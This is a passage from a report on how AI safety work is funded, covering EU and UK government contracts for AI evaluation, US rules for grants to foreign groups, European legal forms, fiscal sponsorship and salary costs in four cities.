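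Dedicated calls also partly address the complaint about speed, since the Alignment Project took about half as long as the ERC. Delay most harms research on current models. A theory of how to estimate rare failures should still be useful after 11 months, while a list of one model's weaknesses may not be. Researchers can limit the harm by proposing a method they can apply to whatever models exist when the grant begins.

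ERC grants depend less on individual donors than most AI safety funding does. The ERC's budget comes from the European Union, so a grantee in Prague would lose nothing if Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn changed his priorities. Researchers can usually take an ERC grant with them if they change universities, whereas an Alignment Project agreement ends when the lead researcher leaves the host.

An ERC grant can also help a researcher get a permanent professorship, because universities treat it as strong evidence of quality. The university would then pay the researcher's salary for decades, which no AI safety donor has promised to do.

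## Government contracts

Governments also buy AI safety work from nonprofits, companies and universities. The main recent example is a €9.08 million tender from the European Commission. American organizations seem to have won more of it than European ones.

### How a tender differs from a grant

In a tender, the buyer describes the work and bidders compete to do it well and cheaply, whereas grant applicants usually propose their own projects. For example, the European Commission's *Tender Specifications* for a 2025 contract to build chatbots about two EU laws include a section on "what do we want to buy". A bidder can't offer a printed guide instead, even if they think the public would learn more from it.

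The Commission checks that bidders are not bankrupt, under sanctions or guilty of fraud. Bidders must also prove that they have enough financial capacity, usually with annual accounts, and that they have carried out similar contracts before. Bids that pass these checks compete on quality and price. Members of a consortium can normally combine their accounts and experience, so a new group may qualify by bidding with an older one.

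Losing bidders are not paid for the weeks they spent writing their bids. Even the winner has no guarantee until both sides sign, because the Commission can cancel a competition without compensating anyone. In 2022 it cancelled a competition 20 days after telling a consortium that its bid had succeeded. The consortium had waited more than a year for that answer.

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays after the work is delivered. The contractor keeps any money left over and can spend it on anything, but must cover the loss if the work takes longer than planned.

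### A cash-flow example

Suppose a nonprofit wins a one-year contract for €300,000, which exactly covers its costs of €25,000 a month, mostly for salaries. The buyer pays half after an interim report due at the end of month 6 and half after a final report due at the end of month 12. EU rules generally give the Commission 60 days to approve a report and pay, or 90 days if the work is technically complex. The table assumes that each payment arrives two months after the report is due.

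| End of month | Spent so far | Received so far | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €75,000 | €0 | €75,000 |
| 6 | €150,000 | €0 | €150,000 |
| 8, before payment | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| 8, after payment | €200,000 | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| 12 | €300,000 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| 14, after payment | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |

The nonprofit needs €200,000 of its own money to carry out a contract that covers all its costs. If the buyer asks for changes to the first report and pays a month late, the nonprofit needs €225,000. An advance of 30%, with the rest paid in two equal installments, reduces the largest shortfall to €110,000.

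Few small groups have that much to spare. They can't normally use a project grant to cover the gap, because the donor gave it for other work, and a bank may not want to lend against an unfinished report. Core funding can cover it, so a group with a general grant from a philanthropist can sell services to a government much more easily.

A larger partner can also solve the problem by paying the small group monthly and waiting for the buyer's money itself. In return, it will usually keep part of the price and handle most of the contact with the buyer. But some lead contractors pay their subcontractors only after the buyer has paid them, which leaves the small group with the same shortfall. Before it signs, a nonprofit needs to settle when it will be paid and whether it will be a full member of the consortium, since members usually share legal responsibility for the whole contract, while a subcontractor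 answers only to the lead.

### What the AI Office bought

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The office can test a model, and the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict access. This work requires technical experts, whom the office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the office's funding as €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with.

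The tender, "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", is worth about a fifth of that €46.5 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, announced the upcoming tender in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* in May 2025. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), bids were due on August 25 and Digital Europe, an EU technology program, provided the money.

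The Commission divided the work into six lots, and organizations could bid for each one separately. Five concern particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar duties for all five. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what threshold should trigger concern. They then build new tests that are private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and template for reporting results. They also brief the office regularly on new models and incidents.

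The office can order more complex work when it needs it, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a harmful task with a model's help. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents, for example when they use a web browser to complete a task.

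Keeping the new tests private makes sense, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass. But contractors may then be unable to publish some of their best work, which hurts research groups that depend on publications to attract staff and donors.

### Who won

FAR.AI, based in Berkeley, leads the three-year contract on CBRN risks. Its partners are SecureBio, an American group that assesses biological threats, and SaferAI in Paris, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Three subcontractors provide further expertise.

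SecureBio's role shows why past contracts matter. It had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). It will now adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission, write custom tests and compare AI models' scores with those of human experts. A new group without a finished test would have had much less to offer, even if its ideas were equally good.

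The Commission hired the evaluator METR, the testing company Equistamp and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, to work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). Apart Research assembled the consortium that won the manipulation lot, according to its job advertisement *Research Scientist Manipulation Evals*. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work, which started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

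| Lot | Budget | Organizations involved | Based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp | SaferAI |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, Equistamp, Epoch AI | None |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Apart Research, CeSIA, Equistamp, Transluce, FAR.AI | CeSIA, possibly Apart |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis, TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford | Nearly all |

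These four lots had a combined budget of €6 million. The contractors' announcements and the press coverage don't identify who won the other two lots, cyber offence (€2 million) and the agentic testing interface (€1.08 million). The Commission set the budgets as upper limits before the competition, so the winners may have agreed to lower prices.

The organizations don't say how they divide the money. If each organization named in a lot received an equal share, SaferAI would get €300,000 and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, €240,000. Counting the whole sociotechnical lot as European would bring the EU total to €1.74 million, or 29% of the €6 million. Apart describes itself as globally distributed, and counting it as European too would raise the share to 33%.

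The real figure could easily differ, since subcontractors often do less work than full members. If the three members of the CBRN consortium split everything among themselves, SaferAI's share would double to €600,000. The two remaining lots add even more uncertainty. Assuming equal shares and not counting Apart as European, organizations in the EU won 19% of the full €9.08 million if they won neither lot and 53% if they won both.

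Most of the identifiable European money is in the sociotechnical lot. In the other three lots, the EU share is only 11% to 16%, so an EU tender on catastrophic risks mainly paid American specialists. This did little to build up European safety groups, though it isn't necessarily bad for Europe, since the AI Office needs good tests more than it needs local suppliers.

### Do general consultants win by default?

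In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (August 2025), an adviser at the procurement company Tendery wrote that AI safety groups were missing out on these contracts because they did not apply. The adviser said that contracts worth millions went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. The adviser used the AI Office tender as the main example and offered free help with bids.

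The results of that tender contradict this prediction. Specialist AI safety and evaluation groups won three of the four lots with identifiable winners, and those three account for 80% of the four lots' combined budget. Technopolis is the only general consultancy leading one of the four, and its partners include Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines how algorithms treat people. Its lot also covers public policy subjects such as discrimination, where consultants have more experience than they do with AI systems that escape control.

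The post probably had little to do with this outcome. Its webinar for potential bidders was on August 18, a week before the deadline, which left little time to form a consortium and write a bid. News of the tender had already been circulating since May.

The adviser may still be right about other contracts. The complaint also covered driverless transport, robotics and information security, where AI safety groups have less of an advantage and may never hear about the call. It would also fit the AI Office results if the main problem is that safety groups don't bid, since those that did often won. A list of losing bidders would make the test much stronger. It would show whether consultants competed for the CBRN, loss-of-control and manipulation lots and lost because expertise counted for more than experience with paperwork, or whether they didn't bid and so left these lots unusually easy to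 win.

According to the adviser's rules of thumb, organizations with fewer than 15 people need a partner to bid, those with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and all need at least one significant past project. Most of the groups that rely on small grants would therefore have to join someone else's bid, and they would first need to know a suitable lead contractor.

Location can be a barrier too. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and the United States belong to an international agreement that opens many government contracts to each other's suppliers, but Kenya and India do not. In a reply under the post, the adviser quoted an AI-generated summary of the tender, according to which the country rules don't apply to subcontractors. If that is correct, a group in Nairobi could have taken part, but only if an eligible bidder agreed to include it.

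### Contracts without a competition

National governments sometimes buy directly from one supplier. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry that runs the AI Security Institute, awarded SaferAI £63,542.92 to review the institute's methods for assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). DSIT published no call for bids, on the grounds that SaferAI had no competition for technical reasons.

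A much larger award went to Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. According to DSIT's *International Resource* notice (April 2025), Mila got £720,000 to find, employ and pay the specialists who produce the 2025–26 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Much of the money therefore goes on the specialists' pay and does little for Mila's own budget.

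Mila had also received an earlier contract without competition. The ministry said on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, that only Mila could supply the services. This is plausible for a report that Bengio and Mila had already produced together. Changing suppliers halfway through would have been disruptive, but awarding contracts for this reason makes it hard for other suppliers to get started.

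Direct awards spare a small group the expense of a competitive bid. But officials can only choose an organization they already know, so these contracts have the same weakness as grants that funders make through their networks. SaferAI was well placed because it already advised governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute bought help with testing models' cyber and autonomous capabilities from a government list of pre-approved AI suppliers, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. A nonprofit would have had to join the list before it could bid. Price counted for 20% of the marks and social value for 10%.

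### Does a contract make a group more independent?

A government contract gives an AI safety group income that doesn't depend on Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn. It can also impress other governments and donors, because a public body has checked the group's accounts and accepted its work. The group can spend any surplus as freely as core funding. A policy group in Brussels may benefit more from being able to say that European taxpayers provide part of its budget than from the surplus.

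The amounts are modest, though. An equal share would be €100,000 a year for the CBRN lot and €80,000 a year for the manipulation lot. SaferAI received a $311,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, so its share of the EU contract is more likely to supplement such grants than replace them.

Donors may even be subsidizing this kind of work, judging by Apart's job advertisement. Apart is offering $130,000 to $200,000 a year for research on manipulation tests and expects to hire more than one person. Two people at the bottom of that range would cost about €220,000 a year, more than half of what the consortium's five organizations can share annually. Apart doesn't say that the EU contract pays these salaries, and it presumably has other money for them.

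The risk of dependence comes largely from having only one customer. Several governments might want help with testing AI, but only the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act against general-purpose models. A group that hires three people for this work will need another contract when the current ones end around the start of 2029, so it may hesitate to annoy the officials who could award one.

The European Commission (2026) announced in July that it would help establish an EU capacity for evaluating AI models and strengthen third-party assessment. This could lead to more contracts for outside groups or to a permanent European body with less need for them.

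The AI Office also depends on its contractors. Apart calls the office "severely capacity-constrained" in an advertisement, where it has a reason to stress this, but the office's trouble recruiting supports the claim. Equistamp works on all three of the lots that specialist safety groups won, and FAR.AI works on two. If they share a mistaken assumption about how to test models, the office may have few other experts who would notice. The office would also struggle to replace such a contractor quickly, which gives the better-known ones some freedom to disagree with it.

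### When a contractor also lobbies

Several contractors also try to influence the law that their work supports. Apart contributed to three of the four working groups for the AI Act's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act. It also sits on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on implementing the Act. At the same time, it is developing tests that could help the AI Office fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

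This gives Apart an incentive to recommend rules that require more testing, because it sells tests. A developer facing a large fine could also argue that the evidence came from an organization that had campaigned for tougher rules. METR is open to the same attack, since its head, Beth Barnes, has publicly said that people should "freak out" about AI risk. A tester's opinions don't make a well-designed test wrong, but weak results from a known campaigner would be very easy to dismiss.

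Ties to AI companies could make a contractor too lenient. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and evaluators often depend on such companies for access to unreleased models. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of the AI company G42. Either group could lose work or access by upsetting a developer. This seems at least as serious a threat to the quality of enforcement as lobbying, because a regulator can spot a contractor's public campaign more easily than a test the contractor made slightly too easy.

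A contractor could also stop criticizing its client's mistakes, though at least one group, CeSIA, did not. After the Commission proposed looser AI rules in late 2025, CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* argued that the changes would let AI providers judge their own cases. CeSIA may have written this before its contract was final, so it is better evidence that critics can win EU contracts than that they remain critical afterwards. Silence is also much harder to observe than criticism, because it leaves no published article.

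EU procurement rules let the Commission reject a bidder whose other interests could affect its work, and contractors must report conflicts that arise later. A complete ban on advocacy would go too far in such a small field. In spring 2026, 35 organizations and researchers called the Advisory Forum the only formal way for civil society to take part in applying the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Excluding every contractor from the forum would remove some of the people who understand the tests best.

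Narrower limits would deal with most of the problem. A contractor could publish its contracts and corporate clients, keep its lobbyists away from confidential test results, and stay out of Forum discussions about how much testing the Commission should buy. The AI Office could also ask a second group to repeat any test that might lead to a fine. Small nonprofits would struggle most with separating their staff, since the same two or three people often write the research, brief officials and apply for money.

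## Legal forms and the rules for moving grants across borders

Before a donor in California can pay a group in Prague or Nairobi, someone has to make sure the payment complies with US tax law. The group also needs a legal form that lets it receive a grant and employ people, or a sponsor that will do both on its behalf. Large funders handle this routinely, but for a new group the paperwork can take months and use up a noticeable share of the first grant.

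### Two ways for an American foundation to give abroad

The strictest rules apply to private foundations, which are charities that get their money from one or a few donors. They can give fairly freely to public charities, a US category for schools, hospitals and charities with broad support. Some foreign groups have obtained this status from the IRS, the US tax authority, but most have not. To fund a foreign group without it, a foundation must use either expenditure responsibility or equivalency determination. If it uses neither, the IRS taxes the grant and expects the foundation to recover as much of it as possible. The initial tax is 20%, or $40,000 on a $200,000 grant.

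**Expenditure responsibility** means that the foundation supervises how the group spends one particular grant. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the steps:

1. The foundation looks into the group's history, managers and experience.
2. An officer of the group signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated purpose, keep records, repay anything it misspends, and stay out of lobbying and elections with this money.
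3. The group reports each year on its spending and progress.
4. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS every year until the group has spent it all.

Missing one step can make the whole grant taxable. The IRS ruled against one foundation that left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake after the deadline. The rules are more lenient when a grantee misuses the money, and the foundation owes no tax if it takes reasonable steps to recover the loss and suspends further payments.

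The group must also keep the grant in a separate account, according to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*. This burden is small with one grant but larger with five.

**Equivalency determination** is a finding that a foreign group would count as a public charity if it were American. A US-qualified lawyer, accountant or tax agent examines the group and writes an opinion that the foundation can rely on for up to two years. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-53* (2017), the opinion should come with the group's statutes in English and describe its activities. It should also confirm that nobody owns a share of the group's assets, that another charity or a government would receive them if the group closed, and that lobbying is only a minor activity. Since 2015, a foundation that wants the safest legal position has needed this opinion even if it has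 a sworn statement from the grantee. Some older guidance, including the Council on Foundations page, suggests that the sworn statement can be enough.

Foundations often buy this service from a specialist such as NGOsource, which keeps groups that qualify in a shared repository so that a second American funder can use the same certificate with little extra work for the group. NGOsource accepts machine translations of the statutes and doesn't ask for audited accounts (*Equivalency Determination*, 2023). It asks most groups for five years of income figures, but a new group can give honest estimates for the missing years.

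The table shows what CAF America, a US charity that passes donors' money to groups abroad, charges and requires for each route.

| | Expenditure responsibility | Equivalency determination |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $400 | $1,000 |
| Review, once the application is complete | 4 to 6 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Approval lasts | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Proof of broad public support | No | Yes |
| Separate accounting and annual reports | Yes | No |
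| Can fund charitable work by a company | Yes | No |

Expenditure responsibility is cheaper and faster, but CAF America's *Expenditure Responsibility & Equivalency Determination* rules it out for general support. The IRS requires a charitable purpose but doesn't seem to require a narrow project, so the restriction is probably CAF America's own precaution. This restriction matters a great deal to small groups that depend on core funding. A foundation can use either route, and the Council on Foundations recommends equivalency determination for general support, long-term relationships and groups that will pass the money on to others.

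### The public support test

For many AI safety groups, the hardest part of equivalency is showing that they have enough donors. A group normally needs to get at least a third of its support from the public over five years, and a gift from one private donor counts toward that third only up to 2% of total support. CAF America tells applicants to look for at least 17 donors, since 17 times 2% is 34%.

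Suppose a group receives $200,000 from a private foundation and $5,000 from each of ten individuals. Its total support is $250,000, so only $5,000 of the foundation's money counts. With the $50,000 from individuals, $55,000 counts, or 22% of the total, and the group fails the main test. It might still pass a looser test, which requires only 10% along with other evidence that the group serves the public and seeks its support.

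If the same $200,000 came from a public charity or a government, all of it would normally count, and the group would pass easily. A public research grant can therefore make a group easier for American foundations to fund. A group less than five years old only needs a reasonable expectation of passing, but that is hard to argue if one private foundation funds its whole budget.

Policy groups also face limits on lobbying. Under expenditure responsibility, a group can't spend the grant on influencing legislation, though it can lobby with other money. Under equivalency, lobbying must remain a minor part of all its work, whoever funds it. US law counts attempts to influence foreign legislatures as lobbying, but generally not research that presents the facts fully and fairly, or technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing. An institute that briefs diplomats therefore has much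 more freedom than one that urges members of parliament to vote for a bill.

### Who legally makes the payment

A grantee needs to know which legal entity will pay, because funders often use several. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who recommend its grants work at a limited liability company that makes no grants itself. The money comes from a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organization called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, or the Good Ventures Foundation.

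Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it has to use one of the two routes. The public charity avoids the special foundation taxes, but it still has to make sure foreign grantees use its money for charitable purposes. The Action Fund has much more freedom to pay for lobbying.

Donor-advised funds, such as the one that pays Jaan Tallinn's grants, follow rules close to those for foundations. The U.S. Code (2023) taxes any payment from such a fund to an individual, so a researcher in Manila without an organization can't be paid from one directly. For grants to foreign groups, the fund's sponsoring charity either exercises expenditure responsibility or relies on an equivalency opinion. Regulations that the Treasury proposed in 2023 would confirm that sponsoring charities can rely on these opinions, as Morgan Lewis' *IRS Proposes Regulations for Excise Taxes on Taxable Distributions* (2023)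 explains. The regulations are not final, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*, but the 2017 guidance already lets the charities do this.

A donor can also give through an LLC that is not a charity. The LLC can support nonprofits, invest in companies and pay for political campaigns without either procedure. This makes it the simplest American payer for a foreign group, although the group may have to check whether its own country taxes the gift. The LLC's owners can take their money back, but they get no charitable deduction for putting it in.

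A group can receive money from several kinds of American organization at once. CFG, a Brussels think tank on emerging technology, lists two large US sponsors of donor-advised funds and the American arm of Giving What We Can among its supporters. Its founding money came from two other foundations and covers its basic costs for five years.

### Legal forms in five European countries

The times below are rough estimates. Opening a bank account often takes longer than registering the organization, especially if its founders are foreigners or its first income comes from abroad.

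| Form | Set-up | Tax status | Political activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German charitable company (gGmbH) | Notary, company register and €25,000 in capital, half of it paid in at the start; two to four months | The tax office checks the statutes, then reviews the group's actual work every few years | Allowed only in support of a charitable purpose listed in law |
| French association | Two founders and a declaration to the authorities; one to four weeks | Usually no business taxes; the tax office can take six months to confirm that donors get a deduction | Free to campaign, but a mainly political group can't offer deductions |
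| Belgian international nonprofit (AISBL) | Notary and royal decree; three to six months | Usually outside ordinary company tax; donor deductions need separate approval | Few limits; many Brussels advocacy groups use this form |
| Dutch foundation (stichting) | One founder and a notary; one to two weeks | Public-benefit status (ANBI) takes about two months more | Broad freedom; even political parties can have ANBI status |
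| Swiss association | Two founders and written statutes; as little as a day | The canton decides on tax exemption, often after several months | Allowed as a means to a public purpose, but not as the main aim |

A French or Swiss association is the cheapest to start, but its members can usually vote out the board. A Dutch foundation has no members, so its board keeps control, which suits founders who worry that newcomers could change the mission. The German company has shareholders who can't take profits, and a US tax adviser preparing an equivalency opinion will want to see that restriction in the statutes.

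German charity law requires a clause stating that a group's remaining assets will go to another charity if it closes, and American funders look for one. Founders who include it from the start may avoid another visit to the notary and another review by the tax office.

Belgium's international nonprofit form requires a royal decree, which makes it slow for a group that needs its first grant this year. The founders can start with an ordinary Belgian nonprofit, which needs no decree, and convert it later. An international form also has little practical value for a group that only wants to run a course in one city.

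### The Attac ruling

Germany has the best-known example of a campaigning group losing its charitable status. Attac, a network that criticizes economic globalization, campaigned for a tax on financial transactions and against tax avoidance, among other causes. In 2014 Frankfurt's tax office withdrew its status because it considered the group's work too political. A court in the state of Hesse sided with Attac in 2016, but the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, overturned that decision in January 2019.

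German law lists the purposes that count as charitable. Attac relied mainly on education, which includes political education. The Federal Fiscal Court held that education must be open-minded, and that a charity can't count campaigns to push through its own solutions as education. A group can still influence politics in support of another listed purpose, such as environmental protection, so an environmental group can press for a stricter emissions law. Attac lost again when the case returned to Hesse, and it filed a constitutional complaint in 2021.

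Preventing an AI catastrophe is not on the list. The nearest entries are science, education and civil protection. A group that studies dangerous AI capabilities and explains its findings to officials should be fairly safe, because its political contact follows from its research. A group that registers as an educational charity but spends most of its budget campaigning to ban large training runs will be much closer to Attac's position. Many policy groups do something in between and can't be sure how their local tax office will judge their work.

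If a group loses its charitable status, its donors lose their deduction, it may owe tax for earlier years, and large gifts to it may become subject to gift tax. Many German foundations can give only to charitable bodies, so they would have to stop funding it. An American foundation could continue under expenditure responsibility, but some of its money might then go to taxes.

The ruling still allows some public comment. In 2022 the German finance ministry told tax offices that a charity can occasionally speak out on current events outside its purpose, as when a sports club condemns racism. A group that wants to do much more can set up a second, non-charitable organization for campaigning, with separate accounts, but a three-person group may find the added costs hard to justify.

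### Fiscal sponsorship

A new group can avoid most of this by joining a fiscal sponsor. In the fullest version, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, signs contracts, holds the money and normally owns the project's name, software and data. The project's leaders run the daily work, but the sponsor's board is legally responsible and can overrule them. In a looser version, the project has its own legal entity, staff and property, and the sponsor accepts donations for it and passes them on as grants.

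Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10% of income. The Cape Town research fellowship's budget allocates 8% to its sponsor. The fee covers bookkeeping, legal checks and reports to donors, which the project would otherwise have to buy or do itself.

Employing staff is harder when they and the sponsor are in different countries. An American charity usually can't add someone in Nairobi to its US payroll. It can hire the person as a contractor or pay a local company, called an employer of record, to formally employ them. Contractors are cheaper, partly because the sponsor avoids employer payroll charges, but a tax office may decide that a full-time contractor is really an employee. Having a sponsor also doesn't exempt a project from local laws, such as India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act or rules on registering foreign lobbying.

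The contract also needs to cover the end of the relationship, mainly how much notice each side must give, whether the remaining money and the project's work will move to a successor, and who will pay for the transfer. A charity can't simply hand its assets to the founders, so another suitable organization has to receive them.

### How Effective Ventures let its projects go

Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, is an example of a large sponsor that decided to close. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Effective Ventures housed eleven projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The two charities later paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates*.

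Zach Robinson, who became head of the American charity in January 2023, explains the decision to close in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The sponsor had grown faster than its administration, and in mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had just started. It had no policy for handling a project that endangered the others. After FTX collapsed, the sponsor's lawyers restricted what staff could say in public, including staff whose projects had no interest in discussing FTX. A lawsuit over one project's actions would also have imposed costs on all the others, and most of the projects wanted to leave.

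Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that every project would become independent, probably within one to two years. Giving What We Can left on August 31, 2024. The other dates come from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025):

- GovAI left on November 15, 2024.
- Forethought, a research group, left on February 28, 2025.
- 80,000 Hours left on March 31, 2025.
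- Non-Trivial, a program for teenagers, left on April 11, 2025.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had still not left more than two years after the announcement. Its progress report, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), says the move had taken longer than planned.

Leaving was also expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant for CEA's move and a separate one to the American charity for the same purpose. 80,000 Hours (2025) had to create two British organizations, each with its own board. One runs the website, podcast and advice service, and the other is a registered charity that receives donations and owns the intellectual property.

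This closure was about as orderly as such a closure can be, because the projects had years of notice and a rich donor paid some of the costs. A three-person project in Belgrade would have had less to move, but it would have been much less likely to find a donor for its legal bills. Robinson still thinks fiscal sponsors are useful, and some project leaders told him during the crisis that joining had been the right choice.

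Groups can check a sponsor's accounts for low free reserves, roughly the money it can spend on any purpose. Most of a sponsor's money may be reserved for particular projects, so a large balance doesn't show that it can pay for an emergency of its own. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) had free reserves of −£1.3 million in June 2024 and only £62,563 a year later, even though it then held £11.7 million in net current assets.

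### Donations between EU countries

European donors face a different obstacle, since their tax relief has traditionally depended on giving to a charity in their own country. In the leading case, a German taxpayer named Hein Persche gave goods worth about €18,000 to a care home in Portugal, and his tax office refused the deduction because the recipient was not German. In January 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't refuse the deduction for that reason alone and must let the donor show that the foreign charity meets the standards set for domestic ones.

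A German who gives to a French AI safety group may have to show that its statutes and actual work satisfy German law, because the *Persche* judgment didn't create a European charity status. Few people will collect that evidence for a €50 gift. The Attac ruling can also matter, because a French group may fail the test if it is too political for German charitable status. Since 2024 Germany has had a public register of donation recipients, which charities elsewhere in the EU can apply to join. Once a charity is listed, its donors should have less work to do.

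Transnational Giving Europe, a network of foundations, lets donors get an ordinary local tax receipt for gifts to charities in other countries. The donor gives to the network's partner at home, a partner in the other country checks the charity, and the first partner then sends the money. The network usually keeps about 5% of gifts up to €100,000. A German with a 42% tax rate who gives €10,000 saves €4,200 in tax and pays a €500 fee, so the route is well worth using. For very small gifts, the time the process takes may matter more than the fee.

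The judgment is of little help outside the EU. For example, it gives a German donor no comparable way to deduct a gift to a group in Nairobi. Britain ended tax relief for gifts to EU charities in 2024, so a London donor who wants relief for supporting a group in Prague must now give through a British charity.

### A $200,000 grant by two routes

Suppose an American donor wants to give $200,000 to three researchers in Amsterdam who have no organization yet. The researchers could register a Dutch foundation and receive the grant through CAF America under expenditure responsibility, or they could join an American fiscal sponsor.

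CAF America's *DAG Gift Form* (2024) sets a fee of 8% on the first $100,000 and 4% on the next $200,000, which comes to $12,000 in this example. The example assumes the fiscal sponsor charges 8% and an employer of record costs $600 a month per person. The other set-up times and costs are also assumptions, except for CAF America's review time.

| | Own Dutch foundation | American fiscal sponsor |
|---|---|---|
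| Set-up | 2 weeks to register, 6 for a bank account | 4 weeks for the sponsor's checks and contract |
| Review or hiring | 4 to 6 weeks for CAF America's review | 2 weeks to hire through an employer of record |
| Payment | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **Total delay** | **14 to 16 weeks** | **8 weeks** |
| Intermediary's fee | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Notary, bookkeeping and payroll | $8,000 | Included in the fee |
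| Employer of record | None | $21,600 |
| **Left for salaries and research** | **$180,000** | **$162,400** |

The group gets $17,600 more through the Dutch foundation, but the money arrives six to eight weeks later. If the three can't take other work while they wait, and each would otherwise earn $5,000 a month, the delay costs them about $21,000 to $28,000 in lost pay, which is more than they save in fees. If they can stay in their current jobs until the grant arrives, the delay costs them little.

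The sponsor could hire them as contractors instead. They would then keep $184,000, the most of any option. But they would have less protection if they fell ill, and the Dutch tax office might question the arrangement.

The direct route could also fail at the review. CAF America asks for audited financial statements even under expenditure responsibility, and a two-month-old organization has none. Before paying a notary, the founders would need to find out whether CAF America would accept a budget or opening accounts instead. They would also have to describe a specific project, since CAF America wouldn't pass on the grant as general support.

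With another $200,000 in the second year, the foundation would cost about $19,000 in fees and administration, compared with $37,600 for the sponsor and employer of record. If CAF America's approval is still valid, the second payment could also arrive faster. A large funder that does its own legal checks could pay the foundation directly and save it the $12,000 fee as well. The researchers could therefore start with the sponsor, register the foundation while they work, and move to it when the first grant ends, if the sponsor's contract lets them take their research with them.

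## Salaries and the cost of living

The Amsterdam researchers kept $180,000 of their $200,000 grant if they set up their own foundation. In the Bay Area, that would pay for one researcher for about 13 months. It could pay for more than two and a half years in Berlin or Prague, and perhaps nearly five in Nairobi.

### What $200,000 buys in four places

A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. A simple formula gives the number that a grant pays for:

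Person-years = grant × (1 − overhead share) ÷ (gross salary × (1 + employer charges))

Employer charges are the social insurance contributions an employer pays on top of gross salary. The example sets overhead at 10%, the cap in the Foresight Institute's last call. This leaves $180,000 for staff in every city.

The Bay Area salary is the midpoint of the $120,000 to $190,000 range in FAR.AI's Research Scientist advertisement. On a salary of that size, American employers pay 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes. They usually buy health insurance too, which the example leaves out.

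The Berlin example uses a job at interface, a think tank, that pays €45,600 to €52,800, according to the listing *Policy Researcher in AI Systems, Markets & Governance*. German employers pay another 21.15% of salary for pensions, unemployment, health and long-term care, according to Arbeitskammer's *Sozialversicherungswerte 07 2026* (2026). A levy that protects wages when employers go bankrupt adds 0.15%, as Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg's *Rechengrößen in der Sozialversicherung 2026* (2025) shows.

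A language technology and AI group at Charles University in Prague offers salaries of CZK 60,000 to 120,000, evidently per month. On top of salary, Czech employers pay another 24.8% for social security and 9% for health insurance, according to Boundless' *Country Guides*.

The Nairobi figures are assumptions. The example uses a salary of $36,000, based on the $3,000 a month that the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* in Cape Town pays, and allows 5% for employer charges. It doesn't use ILINA's $12,000 because that is a fellowship stipend rather than a year's salary.

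The table uses exchange rates of $1.16 and 24.25 Czech crowns to the euro. The crown rate comes from the employer costs in Employsome's *Minimum Wage in the Czech Republic*.

| Place | Gross salary | Employer charges | Cost of a person-year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | $155,000 | 7.65% | $166,900 | 1.1 |
| Berlin | $57,100 | 21.3% | $69,200 | 2.6 |
| Prague | $51,700 | 33.8% | $69,100 | 2.6 |
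| Nairobi | $36,000 | 5% | $37,800 | 4.8 |

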